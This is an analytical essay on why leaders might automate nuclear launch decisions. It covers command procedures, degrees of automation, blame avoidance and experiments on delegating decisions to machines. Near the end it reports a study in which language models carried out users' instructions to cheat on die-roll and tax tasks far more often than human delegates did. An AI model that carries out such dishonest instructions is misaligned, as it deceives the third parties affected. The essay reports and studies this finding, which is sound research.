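# Why political leaders might hand nuclear launch decisions to algorithms

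## Who decides on a nuclear launch, and what handing the decision to a machine would mean

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In nearly all of them, one person, the head of state or government, has the authority to order their use, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making: Individual versus Group Process*. Leaders delegate most of their work, giving other people or machines the power to make decisions for them, but they have delegated far less control over nuclear weapons. Some have authorised officers in advance to fire under stated conditions, but there is no public evidence that any state has handed the launch decision wholly to a machine.

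As recently as 2021, at least some officials in Washington found it odd that a leader would hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. The Defense Department's reaction was "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?", he recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

A leader might hand the launch decision to a machine for several reasons. Some of the blame might then fall on the machine. A machine can act within the minutes that a missile attack allows, even after an enemy has killed the leader. A threat may also be easier to believe if it no longer depends on anyone's nerve. Armed forces have their own reasons to want fast and reliable procedures, and a leader can end up with less choice than the law suggests. How much these reasons matter depends on what the leader would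 be giving up, so this section starts with how the decision works now.

### How a US launch decision works

The American procedure is the best documented. It relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, procedures and links a state uses to warn and order its nuclear forces. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

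Many of the decisions about a nuclear launch are made years before any alarm. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists traces the process in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners turn that guidance into targets and then into strike options, and lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The options go into a "black book" that stays near the president. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use quickly, planners cut it down to a version that a former military aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu.

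When a ballistic missile lifts off anywhere in the world, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to three places: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars detect the missile later in its flight.

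Officers then must say how confident they are that an attack is under way. They compare satellite data with radar data because two sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to produce the same error. But Greg Weaver, a former senior official for nuclear strategy on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty". Junior advisers join an emergency conference first, followed by more senior ones, until somebody asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably be brought in immediately.

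The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. The president can pick one from the black book or, if time allows, ask planners to build a new one. The president can also wait. Firing in retaliation after sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads land is called launch on warning, and US forces stand ready for it, but no rule obliges a president to do it. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and answer with whatever remains, as Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*

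Riding out an attack makes sense only for a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Confidence in that ability rests mostly on submarines at sea, which are no help if nobody is left to give the order. Decapitation is an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their links to their forces before they can order retaliation. The United States guards against it by always keeping a flying command post ready to take off within minutes.

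A president who decides to launch must first read out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which proves their identity but does not launch the missiles. The command center then turns the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the message with codes from their own safes. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew "votes" by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused, and nobody can recall them after launch.

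A president could also start the process without any warning of attack. There would then be no deadline, and General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask why they were having the conversation at all. A machine's speed would help little in that situation, so what case there is for automating a launch decision mostly concerns retaliation.

### One person's authority

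In this procedure, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to a separate Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority. Officers must refuse a plainly illegal order, but the briefing suggests that legal doubts would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Lawyers trace the president's "sole authority" to the constitutional role of commander in chief and to ordinary statutes. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* adds that past presidents have occasionally delegated this authority.

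Sole presidential authority over nuclear use began with a leader taking the decision away from other people, so anyone who expects leaders to give it away has to explain what would outweigh their wish to control it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, drafted the order to bomb Japan in 1945, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. But Harry Truman insisted in his memoir that the final decision had been his: "Let there be no mistake about it." Knight-Boyle thinks Truman took control of nuclear use that August probably in large part because he had been excluded from most of the planning. Dumbacher says he wanted to limit the generals. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, and that he had it simply because of history.

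The authority to launch is also different from the ability to launch. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) applies this distinction to all nine nuclear-armed states. A US president has the authority to order a launch, but only the crews can physically fire the weapons, and they may not do so without an order. Separating authority from ability helps with what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma, which is that weapons should always fire when the right person orders it and never otherwise. Full automation would recombine the two in a computer system.

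Other states divide responsibility for a launch differently. Russia's current doctrine, the Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), leaves the decision to the president and lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use. In practice, Lewis and Tertrais report, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together, and the General Staff holds the launch codes. It is unclear from the outside whether the president could proceed if the other two refused.

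In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, as the UK government confirms in *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2025). Even so, parliamentary systems tend to treat the decision as collective, while presidential systems treat it as one person's, according to an article in War on the Rocks. All British nuclear weapons are on submarines, which don't have the coded locks that other countries use. The Ministry of Defence argues that the locks would add nothing because so many people on board have to act together to launch.

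China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which President Xi Jinping chairs. Lewis and Tertrais judged that the launch decision would probably be Xi's alone, since he was the only civilian among the commission's seven members at the time. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reported that by October 2026 purges had reduced the commission to Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin.

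### Degrees of handing over

There are many options between a president who decides everything and a machine that decides everything. The table sets out five arrangements, which differ in which choice a person still makes and how long before the launch they make it.

| Arrangement | Human choice that remains | When a person makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision aid | The leader decides whether to launch, at what and when | After the warning |
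| Recommendation the leader normally follows | The leader can depart from the recommendation | After the warning |
| Pre-delegation to officers | The leader chooses the officers and the conditions; the officers decide whether to fire | The leader in advance; the officers during the attack |
| System the leader switches on in a crisis | The leader decides whether to switch it on; officers may still have to send the order | The leader before knowing whether an attack will come; any officers during it |
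| Full automation | People choose the design, the conditions and the moment of switching on, and may keep an override | Before the attack, except for any override |

A decision aid is software that warns, analyses or recommends but leaves the choice to a person. Warning systems already depend on computers in this way, and McGuire wants AI throughout early warning and detection while the president keeps the launch decision. A leader can go from considering the software's recommendations to normally following them without any change in equipment or law. Because only the leader's habit changes, the change is very hard to see from outside, and perhaps from inside too. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could cause this change without anyone having decided on it.

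During the Cold War, the United States and Britain both used pre-delegation, which gives officers authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons under stated conditions. This passes the judgment to another person. An officer who sees that the conditions are met can still wait if something seems wrong. A machine given the same conditions would launch unless its designers had foreseen the reason for doubt.

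A leader who switches on a retaliation system in a crisis is deciding in advance to retaliate if an attack comes and nobody at the top can respond. The Soviet Perimeter system worked roughly like this, but left officers to send the final order. Without officers, such a system would be fully automated while it was on.

Full automation means that a computer system, once switched on, can launch nuclear weapons with no further human decision. People would still have to choose the sensors, the threshold for accepting a warning as real, the targets and the number of weapons, and somebody would have to turn the system on. They could also build in an override, but its effect would depend on its design. If the system launches unless a person sends a signal to stop it, nobody can stop a mistaken launch after an attack cuts the link. If it instead shuts down unless a person keeps renewing its permission,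 a broken link makes it safe, but a decapitation attack also disarms the system, which was probably built to survive one.

A leader who automates the launch decision still chooses how to respond to attacks in general, but gives up the chance to examine the particular attack. That chance is also the leader's last opportunity to doubt a false alarm, since a choice made in advance cannot take account of whatever looks strange on the day. Ronald Reagan, looking back on the few minutes he would have had to decide, asked, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" A leader who feels the same way may think that automating gives up little.

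Military writers usually describe these arrangements in terms of a "loop". A human is in the loop if they must approve each use of force, on the loop if they can only stop it, and out of the loop if they have no part in it once the system is running. The first category follows a 2012 US Defense Department definition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, that requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets.

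The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fit a drone with one operator better than a nuclear launch, which involves dozens of people. Under pre-delegation, or in a crisis system where a duty officer sends the order, the human in the loop is not the president. A leader who approves whatever the screen recommends is also in the loop. Full automation with an override puts a person on the loop if that person has the time and information to use it. Without an override, everyone is out of the loop. Several governments have promised to keep a human in the loop, so it matters which human they mean and what that person would be able to decide.

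### Fixed rules and machine learning

The kind of algorithm also matters. One kind is a fixed rule that people have written out, such as "if sensors indicate nuclear explosions on national territory and every link to the leadership is dead, send the launch order." Anyone with access to the rule can work out what it will do for any set of inputs, so a leader who switches it on knows what they have decided. The rule can still go wrong if the sensors are faulty or the designers failed to imagine some situation.

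In machine learning, engineers choose examples, a type of model and a measure of success, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and often nobody can fully work it out from the finished model. A leader who gave such a model the launch decision would hand over the judgment of what counts as an attack, as well as the response to it. Training data would also be very scarce because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so the examples would have to come from tests, simulations and ordinary launches. Dumbacher calls getting good training data a notable challenge even for a model that only gives early warning.

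The two kinds can be combined, with a learned model judging whether the radar shows an attack and a fixed rule setting the response to one. The rule is easy to read, but its most important input, the model's judgment, is hard to interpret. The same problem arises when a person chooses the response instead. John Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that errors from opaque models could spread through connected systems and shape what leaders believe is happening, possibly without the leaders knowing that AI was involved.

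It is hard to tell how far this has gone. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought it was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. That is a little hard to reconcile with General Anthony Cotton's statement, as head of Strategic Command, that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human still in the loop. Dumbacher reports that most of the current US upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and do not add machine learning. The likely exceptions are nuclear planning, early warning and the merging of intelligence data, which supply the options a president chooses from and the evidence that an attack is happening.

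## Why a leader might hand over a decision to escape blame

A person who delegates a decision may also pass on the blame for it. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli advised rulers to "leave affairs of reproach to the management of others" and keep those "of grace" for themselves. *Receiving credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022) tested the second half of this advice. A nuclear launch could bring a leader more blame than anything else they do, and in most nuclear-armed states everyone would know who had made the decision.

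### Why politicians give up choices

Modern research on blame avoidance mostly concerns decisions far more routine than a nuclear launch. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians have more to fear from blame than to gain from credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. He concluded that legislators will give up a choice when the blame they expect from making it outweighs the appeal of keeping that power. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, develops the idea in *Discretion and Blame Avoidance* (2020).

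One of Hood's examples is congressional pay. In the 1980s Representative Vic Fazio devised a procedure under which pay rises took effect automatically unless the House voted them down. Members could then vote against a rise after the deadline, when their votes no longer mattered. They got the money and could tell voters they had opposed the rise. An automated launch system with an override might similarly let a leader claim to have tried to intervene.

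Legislators can also pass a decision to another body. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) asked why Congress sometimes sets up a regulatory agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. One explanation he considered is that legislators want to escape the political and other burdens of regulating directly. They may also think agencies do the job better, or be unsure how regulation will turn out. Fiorina thought most of these explanations were compatible. Similarly, a leader could automate a launch decision for speed and also welcome the protection from blame.

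Hood's *The Blame Game*, as summarized in Boerbaitz's review, divides blame avoidance into three strategies. Officials can change how an event looks, through spin or by keeping quiet. They can move formal responsibility to someone else. Or they can change how they work, for instance by following strict protocols that leave little to personal judgment. Automating a launch would both move the decision elsewhere and bind it to a protocol.

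Someone given a task may not have agreed to take the blame for it. In LSE's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021), Neil Mitchell gives the example of software engineers whose employer hired them to write code and then blamed them when things went wrong. A leader who automated a launch could also blame the engineers, as well as the contractor and the officers who maintained the system.

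But blame often returns to the politician, which Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, calls "blame reversion". When British fuel prices rose in autumn 2000, 63% of respondents in one poll blamed the government most, even though oil producers were limiting output and world prices were climbing. After a rail crisis that year, however, most people blamed Railtrack, the private company that ran the track. Only 24% in one poll blamed the Labour government, but 42% held the previous Conservative government, which had privatised the railways, "greatly to blame". If voters treated a launch system like the railways, the leader who built it would still be open to blame, while a successor who inherited it might escape.

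### Algorithms as cover

Hood's book includes algorithms and computer programs among the tools for avoiding blame, because they limit the discretion of whoever uses them. In *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) looked for this motive in the criminal justice system of Eau Claire County, Wisconsin. Officials there use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The researchers read official documents and interviewed people involved in the decisions. These officials, like a leader warned of an attack, have to guess what somebody else will do, and people may die if they guess wrong.

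An earlier conference abstract by Wenzelburger, *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy*, listed blame-shifting as one of the software's two main attractions. In the published study, however, officials did not directly mention avoiding blame, and it seemed much less important to them than reducing uncertainty. The program's score gave them odds of reoffending, which they had no other way to estimate. They had previously tended to lock people up when in doubt, but now they relied heavily on the score.

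People seldom admit to avoiding blame, so the officials' silence is only weak evidence against the motive. Inferring the motive from their actions would be just as unsafe because, as Boerbaitz points out, an official who delegates to escape blame may act exactly like one who delegates to get better results.

The officials' wish for less uncertainty may better indicate what a leader would want from a launch algorithm. But COMPAS draws on statistics about past offenders, and a launch algorithm would have no comparable record. A warning system that reported a 94% chance of attack might therefore comfort a leader while giving them little real information.

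Blame could also make a decision aid hard to overrule. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, quotes the legal scholar Harry Surden on a hypothetical judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score that the judge ignored, so it is safer for the judge to follow the score every time. A president who held fire despite a computer's recommendation to launch would leave the same kind of record. But Surden's argument is about what judges expect, and Ozer and colleagues did not find that the public blamed a judge less for following an algorithm.

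### Who would blame the leader

A leader who receives a warning of an attack can launch or hold fire, and the warning can be true or false. The table shows who would probably blame the leader in each of the four outcomes.

| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader launches | Survivors in the enemy country, and neutral states that suffer fallout; some people at home, for failing to prevent the war | Almost everyone, including citizens at home who suffer the enemy's reply |
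| The leader holds | Citizens, officers and allies, especially if the country can no longer retaliate | Very few people, and the public may never hear of the alarm |

Launching on a false alarm would damage a leader's reputation most, because the leader would have started a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting during a real attack is less damaging if the country has a secure second-strike capability, because the leader can still retaliate an hour later. A leader with that capability who cared only about blame would have good reason to wait, and would not need a machine to do it. Fear of blame favours launching mainly when the leader believes the attack will destroy the country's means of retaliation.

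A machine would best protect a leader from blame after a mistaken launch, when the leader could say that the system had failed. But that is also when people would most want to know why a machine had been able to launch at all. If the machine held fire and the alarm proved false, the leader would have little blame to escape and would lose the credit for good judgment.

Legal liability works differently from public blame, because a court would ask what the leader knew, intended and ordered. A leader who approved a plan to destroy cities and then switched on a system to carry it out would still have made the choice a prosecutor would examine. If the system launched on a false alarm, the leader might argue that they had reasonable grounds to trust it. But a leader who launched in person on the same false data could also plead an honest mistake, so automation would add little to the defence. In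 any case, no court has ever tried a leader for using nuclear weapons.

A leader can feel guilty without a public or a court to assign blame. A leader may also dread having to choose, and automation could relieve that dread as soon as the system goes live, even if no attack ever comes. Some accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system describe this kind of relief. It is harder to say whether a leader would feel less guilty after a launch, because some people would feel that the machine had done it, while others would blame themselves for building it.

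### Responsibility gaps and tragic choices

Philosophers have asked whether a machine could, in principle, cause harm for which nobody is to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) traces the debate to a 2004 essay by Andreas Matthias. The essay starts from the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. For example, a driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if they had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Matthias argued that users and designers have only limited control over a machine that learns, because its behaviour changes and is hard to predict. Blaming the machine itself makes little sense, so the result is a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs and nobody is justly to blame.

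Robert Sparrow applied this to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Neither the programmer nor the commanding officer chose the attack, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thought responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that nobody can punish a machine because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires someone to answer for the killing, he concluded that states should not use such weapons.

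Matthias's argument is weaker for a fixed launch rule, because whoever approved the rule knew what it would do. They may not have foreseen a faulty sensor, but faulty sensors are an ordinary engineering risk. The argument fits better when a model has learned its criteria for identifying an attack from data. Even then, a leader who knew the model was unpredictable and gave it control of nuclear weapons anyway would be to blame for that decision. At most, the leader would escape blame for the particular launch.

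Other gaps may matter more in practice. Kneer and Christen describe a list by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci that includes an "active responsibility gap", in which people who design or use a system become less aware of their duties or less motivated to act on them. Officers who maintain an automated launch system might stop seeing it as their job to prevent a mistaken launch.

John Danaher added in 2016 that people will still want to punish someone even if nobody deserves it. They may pick the wrong target, or the machine's owners may encourage them to blame the machine. The public might direct its anger at the leader, as the most visible person in the country, or the leader might manage to redirect that anger to the software.

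Danaher later argued, in a 2022 paper on tragic choices, that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. In a tragic choice, moral considerations conflict and every option involves a serious wrong. Whoever chooses has to live with that wrong, however carefully they chose. A machine feels no guilt, so giving it some of these choices could spare people that burden. Danaher's argument is general, but retaliation after a nuclear attack seems a strong example of a tragic choice. Launching would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, perhaps without saving anyone. Not launching would break the promise to retaliate that was supposed to deter the attack, and might encourage another.

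Extending the argument to a launch raises several problems. Someone still has to write the rule or approve the model, and that person faces the same tragic choice in general form, only earlier and more calmly. The burden of choosing may also be useful, since a leader who expects to live with the result has a reason to question the warning. If the alarm is false, there is no tragic choice, because launching would be a mistake. Nobody can know in advance which alarms are false, so a leader cannot hand over only the tragic cases.

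The people who suffer from a launch would also have an objection. Danaher's argument is about the burden on the person who decides, but survivors and bereaved families may feel that somebody owes them an answer. A leader who arranges not to give one avoids that burden by denying the victims an answer they could have had.

### When delegating would pay

A simple condition shows how these considerations fit together. A leader who cares about blame and control will delegate when

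H − sM > A + C

H is the blame the leader expects from making the decisions personally, and M is the total blame the leader expects the machine's decisions to cause. Both are averages over the four outcomes, weighted by likelihood. s is the share of M that still falls on the leader. A is the blame for abdication, which means giving up a judgment that others think the leader had a duty to make. C is the value the leader places on keeping control.

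Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose H and M are both 100, A is 20 and C is 30. If 60% of the machine's blame reaches the leader, delegating reduces the leader's blame by 100 − 60 = 40. That is less than A + C = 50, so the leader keeps the decision. If only 40% reaches the leader, the reduction is 60 and the leader delegates. The two options are equal when half the blame reaches the leader (s = 0.5).

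The condition does not include the number of people who die. Suppose the machine made worse decisions than the leader and caused twice as much blame, so that M was 200, but only a fifth of that blame reached the leader. Delegating would then spare the leader 100 − 40 = 60, which still exceeds 50. A leader shielded from enough of the blame could therefore gain from installing a machine more likely than the leader to start a war by mistake.

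The polls on fuel prices and railways suggest that s varies a great deal from case to case. A is also uncertain, but it could be large. Hood collects cases in which people drew blame because they refused to use their judgment. After the London Bridge attack in June 2017, parking wardens reportedly fined drivers who had left their cars behind. The fines were legal but caused outrage. In a far graver case, Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, told a court in Jerusalem that he had only followed orders, and the court rejected this defence. Ozer and colleagues found some sign of the same reaction to algorithms, as people blamed a judge more when they thought the judge had abdicated to one.

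A leader can also reduce blame without giving up the decision. Hood describes officials who share a decision among several people or get an outside authority to endorse it. In the illustration, suppose consulting advisers cuts H from 100 to 70. With s at 0.4, delegating to the machine would now save only 70 − 40 = 30, and the leader would keep the decision. A decision aid could reduce blame in a similar way, because the leader could cite its recommendation but would still be free to reject it. The wish to avoid blame is therefore a better reason to adopt a decision aid and nearly always follow it than to adopt full automation.

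### Who would be left to assign blame

After a large nuclear war, few people might be left to blame anyone. The leader might be dead, along with the voters, journalists and judges whose opinion would otherwise matter. In the condition, H and M would both shrink while C stayed the same. If H and M fell to 10, even a perfect shield from blame would save the leader only 10, less than the 30 that control is worth. This serious objection seems to me correct for an all-out exchange.

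 The motive has more force in smaller or earlier events.

If a leader fired one or two nuclear weapons at a military target, or launched one by mistake and the other side chose not to respond, most of the world would survive to judge the decision. An inquiry would follow, and the leader would badly want to be able to say that a machine had failed.

Leaders would decide in peacetime whether to automate, while everyone who might blame them is alive. That timing could push them either way. If war seems very unlikely, H and M are small from the start, whereas the public would blame the leader for abdication as soon as it learned of the system. Secrecy could postpone that blame. But generals and political rivals might already be accusing the leader of leaving the country open to a surprise attack, and automating would give the leader an immediate answer. The leader might also expect to be out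 of office before anything went wrong.

The objection that a nuclear war might leave few people to blame the leader is weakest against private guilt, because only the leader has to survive to feel it. A leader can also dread having to choose even if no war happens. These private feelings are also the hardest part of the motive to observe.

### Autocrats, and leaders who accept blame

Autocrats don't face voters in the same way, but they still have reason to fear blame. Scott Williamson argues in *Autocratic blame games* that the public blames a leader more when it can see clearly who was responsible. Autocrats who share power with ministers or parliaments are therefore better protected. Jordan's king dominates politics, but people tend to direct their anger at the ministers and parliamentarians who govern with him. Rulers who make every decision themselves are more exposed, as Hosni Mubarak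 was when Egyptians rose against him in 2011.

On this reasoning, the autocrats with the most blame to shed would find it hardest to shift it onto a machine. Ministers can take blame for a ruler because people believe they have real influence. A launch system that a ruler had ordered and only he could switch on would look like his own instrument, so s would stay high. State media could blame the machine, and in a closed country some people might believe it. Xi Jinping's purges of the Central Military Commission have also left him with fewer people to share the blame.

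Some leaders have done well by accepting responsibility for painful decisions. Hood describes the British emergency government of 1931, which cut unemployment benefit by a tenth during a deep recession and cut public sector pay so sharply that sailors mutinied. Weeks later, the government won the biggest landslide of the century. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, Tony Blair at first handed control to scientific experts. In the month before the election, he took "personal responsibility" for the response, which included the slaughter of more than ten million animals. He also won by a landslide.

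Both cases show that a leader can survive a decision that hurts many people, which lowers H and weakens the reason to delegate. They don't prove that accepting blame won the election, since voters may have thought the alternatives were worse. Delegating can also reduce the credit a leader gets. In the experiment by Argenton and colleagues, people gave a larger reward to someone who made a fair decision personally than to someone whose delegate made it. A leader who held fire during a false alarm could expect gratitude if the country later found out, but if a machine had held fire, much of that gratitude would go to its designers.

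## Experiments on whether delegating to a machine reduces blame

A launch machine would protect a leader from blame only if s, the share of the machine's blame that still reaches the leader, were low. Nobody has measured s for a nuclear launch, but economists and psychologists have run experiments on smaller decisions, in which people could punish or blame someone who had delegated. Delegating a decision completely usually reduces the blame. Taking a machine's advice reduces it less, and for public officials perhaps not at all.

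### Delegating to a person or a die

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One student, the chooser, could give everyone five points, or could take nine, give nine to a second student and leave one each for the other two. The chooser could also delegate the choice to the second student, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two students could then give up a point to take up to seven from the rest of the group.

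Choosers who picked the unfair split themselves received an average punishment of 4.27 points. When choosers delegated the decision and the delegate picked the unfair split, the choosers received an average of 1.31 points and the delegates 3.96. Delegating reduced the chooser's punishment by about 69%.

The students seem to have expected this, since 17% of choosers delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could. Those who delegated earned 5.93 points on average after punishment, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the losers did not punish it more as the rounds went on. Argenton and colleagues later found the same pattern of punishment among American students online.

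A launch machine has nothing to gain or lose, so a closer comparison is another version of the Zurich game, in which the chooser could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. Choosers received 4.64 punishment points when they picked that split themselves and 2.98 when the die did. Delegating therefore spared them about 36% of the punishment, even though everybody knew that the die had no will of its own.

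Bartling and Fischbacher explain these patterns with a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose observers expect 10% of choosers to pick the unfair split and 50% to delegate, and expect 40% of delegates to pick it. Before anyone acts, the probability of an unfair split is 10% + 50% × 40% = 30%. Delegating raises it to 40%, and the delegate's unfair choice then raises it to 100%. The chooser contributed 10 of the 70 percentage points, and so bears one seventh of the responsibility, while the delegate bears the rest. This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure based only on people's intentions and 21% for one based only on the outcome.

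The measure assigns no responsibility to chance. If a die replaced the delegate in the example, the chooser would bear all the responsibility, because no one else would have raised the probability. But if observers thought that choosers were usually more likely to pick the greedy option than the die was to land on it, delegating would lower the probability and the chooser would bear no responsibility.

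A leader who delegated launch decisions to a machine would be in a similar position. If the public believed that the machine was less likely than a leader to launch by mistake, the leader could claim to have reduced the risk, even after the machine failed. If the public believed the opposite, the leader would share responsibility only with the people who built and ran the system.

### Delegating to a machine

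In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine what another participant earned. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The researchers set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, so that neither kind of delegate was better. The person whose earnings were at stake could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros.

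Delegating to a machine seemed to help people after a failure. Those who had delegated to the algorithm received 12.96 units on average, and those who had relied on their own answers received 8.53. Delegating to a person did not seem to help, as the corresponding averages were 8.26 and 7.29, a difference small enough to be chance.

This is fairly weak evidence. The machine result only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.041). The reported tests also compare people within each group, so they do not establish that machines protect delegators better than people do. On average, even those who failed received a reward, so the study mostly measured how much smaller their rewards became. The machine's advantage was about 44 cents.

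Human delegates took most of the punishment in Zurich and none in Germany, most likely because the Zurich delegates chose to be greedy, while the German ones only got a puzzle wrong. A launch on a false alarm is more like a wrong answer than a greedy choice. If this explanation is right, a leader might not avoid much blame by passing the decision to an officer who then made an honest mistake.

The German participants did not lose credit by delegating. They received 27.00 units when the algorithm succeeded and 23.78 when they succeeded alone, and the difference was not significant. A leader whose machine rightly held fire might therefore keep more public gratitude than Argenton and colleagues' result for human delegates suggests.

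The participants did not exploit the machine's advantage. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could again be due to chance. People were more likely to delegate the worse they thought they had done on the puzzles. Avoiding blame can motivate only someone who expects delegation to reduce it, and these participants either did not expect that or did not care.

Delegation can also make it easier to do something wrong when nobody else is judging. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. In two experiments with about 1,400 people in all, some reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a machine to do it. The share who were honest depended on how they gave the instructions:

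| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. They measured cheating, not blame, so their results don't show that anybody would forgive the cheats, but they are relevant to private guilt. A leader has to look at the exact conditions under which millions of people would die when approving a fixed launch rule, but not when training a model to "preserve the ability to retaliate". Leaders who want to avoid guilt might therefore prefer machine learning.

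Whether the delegate was a machine or a person mattered less. In a later die-roll experiment, people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people. In a tax experiment, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%. But human delegates carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, whereas language models, all since superseded, carried out about 60% to 95%. Even so, 74% of the people who had given instructions said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

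### Following a machine's advice

A leader who takes a machine's advice can shift less blame to it than one who delegates the decision. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested how much advice protects decision-makers from punishment. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charitable cause. Some of them first read advice written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then saw what each decision-maker had done, and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

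Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.33 if an AI had advised the decision-maker to be selfish, and 4.35 if a person had. Following bad advice reduced the punishment by about 20%, whatever its source. Ignoring good advice increased it, to 6.03 points when the advice came from an AI and 6.21 when it came from a person. The Americans held decision-makers slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a person, but did not spend more to punish them. On this evidence, a president who launched on a false alarm would be punished less if a computer had recommended launching, and more if it had recommended waiting.

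*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports a similar result for decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. When a decision seemed racially biased, people held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI had recommended it. Advice from a person had about the same effect.

Ozer and colleagues found that an algorithm's advice did not protect a judge from blame. In their scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. They asked 2,765 Americans, in two samples, to rate the judge's blame from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge who decided alone, a judge who followed an algorithm's recommendation drew more blame, by about 9% of the scale, and a judge who rejected its advice to imprison the driver drew about 6% more. The advice made no difference to whether people would vote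 for the judge. In a third sample of 1,423 people, both differences in blame pointed the same way but were smaller and not significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the algorithm did not protect the judge than that it increased the blame.

The third sample also gave some evidence about abdication. Ozer and colleagues asked whether the judge should have relied more on their own judgment. People who had read that the judge followed the algorithm were more likely to say yes, and those who did blamed the judge more. One comment was that judges "hold the office". Statistically, this belief accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but that share came to less than 2% of the scale. The analysis also cannot rule out that people were already angry with the judge and therefore said the judge should have relied more on their own judgment.

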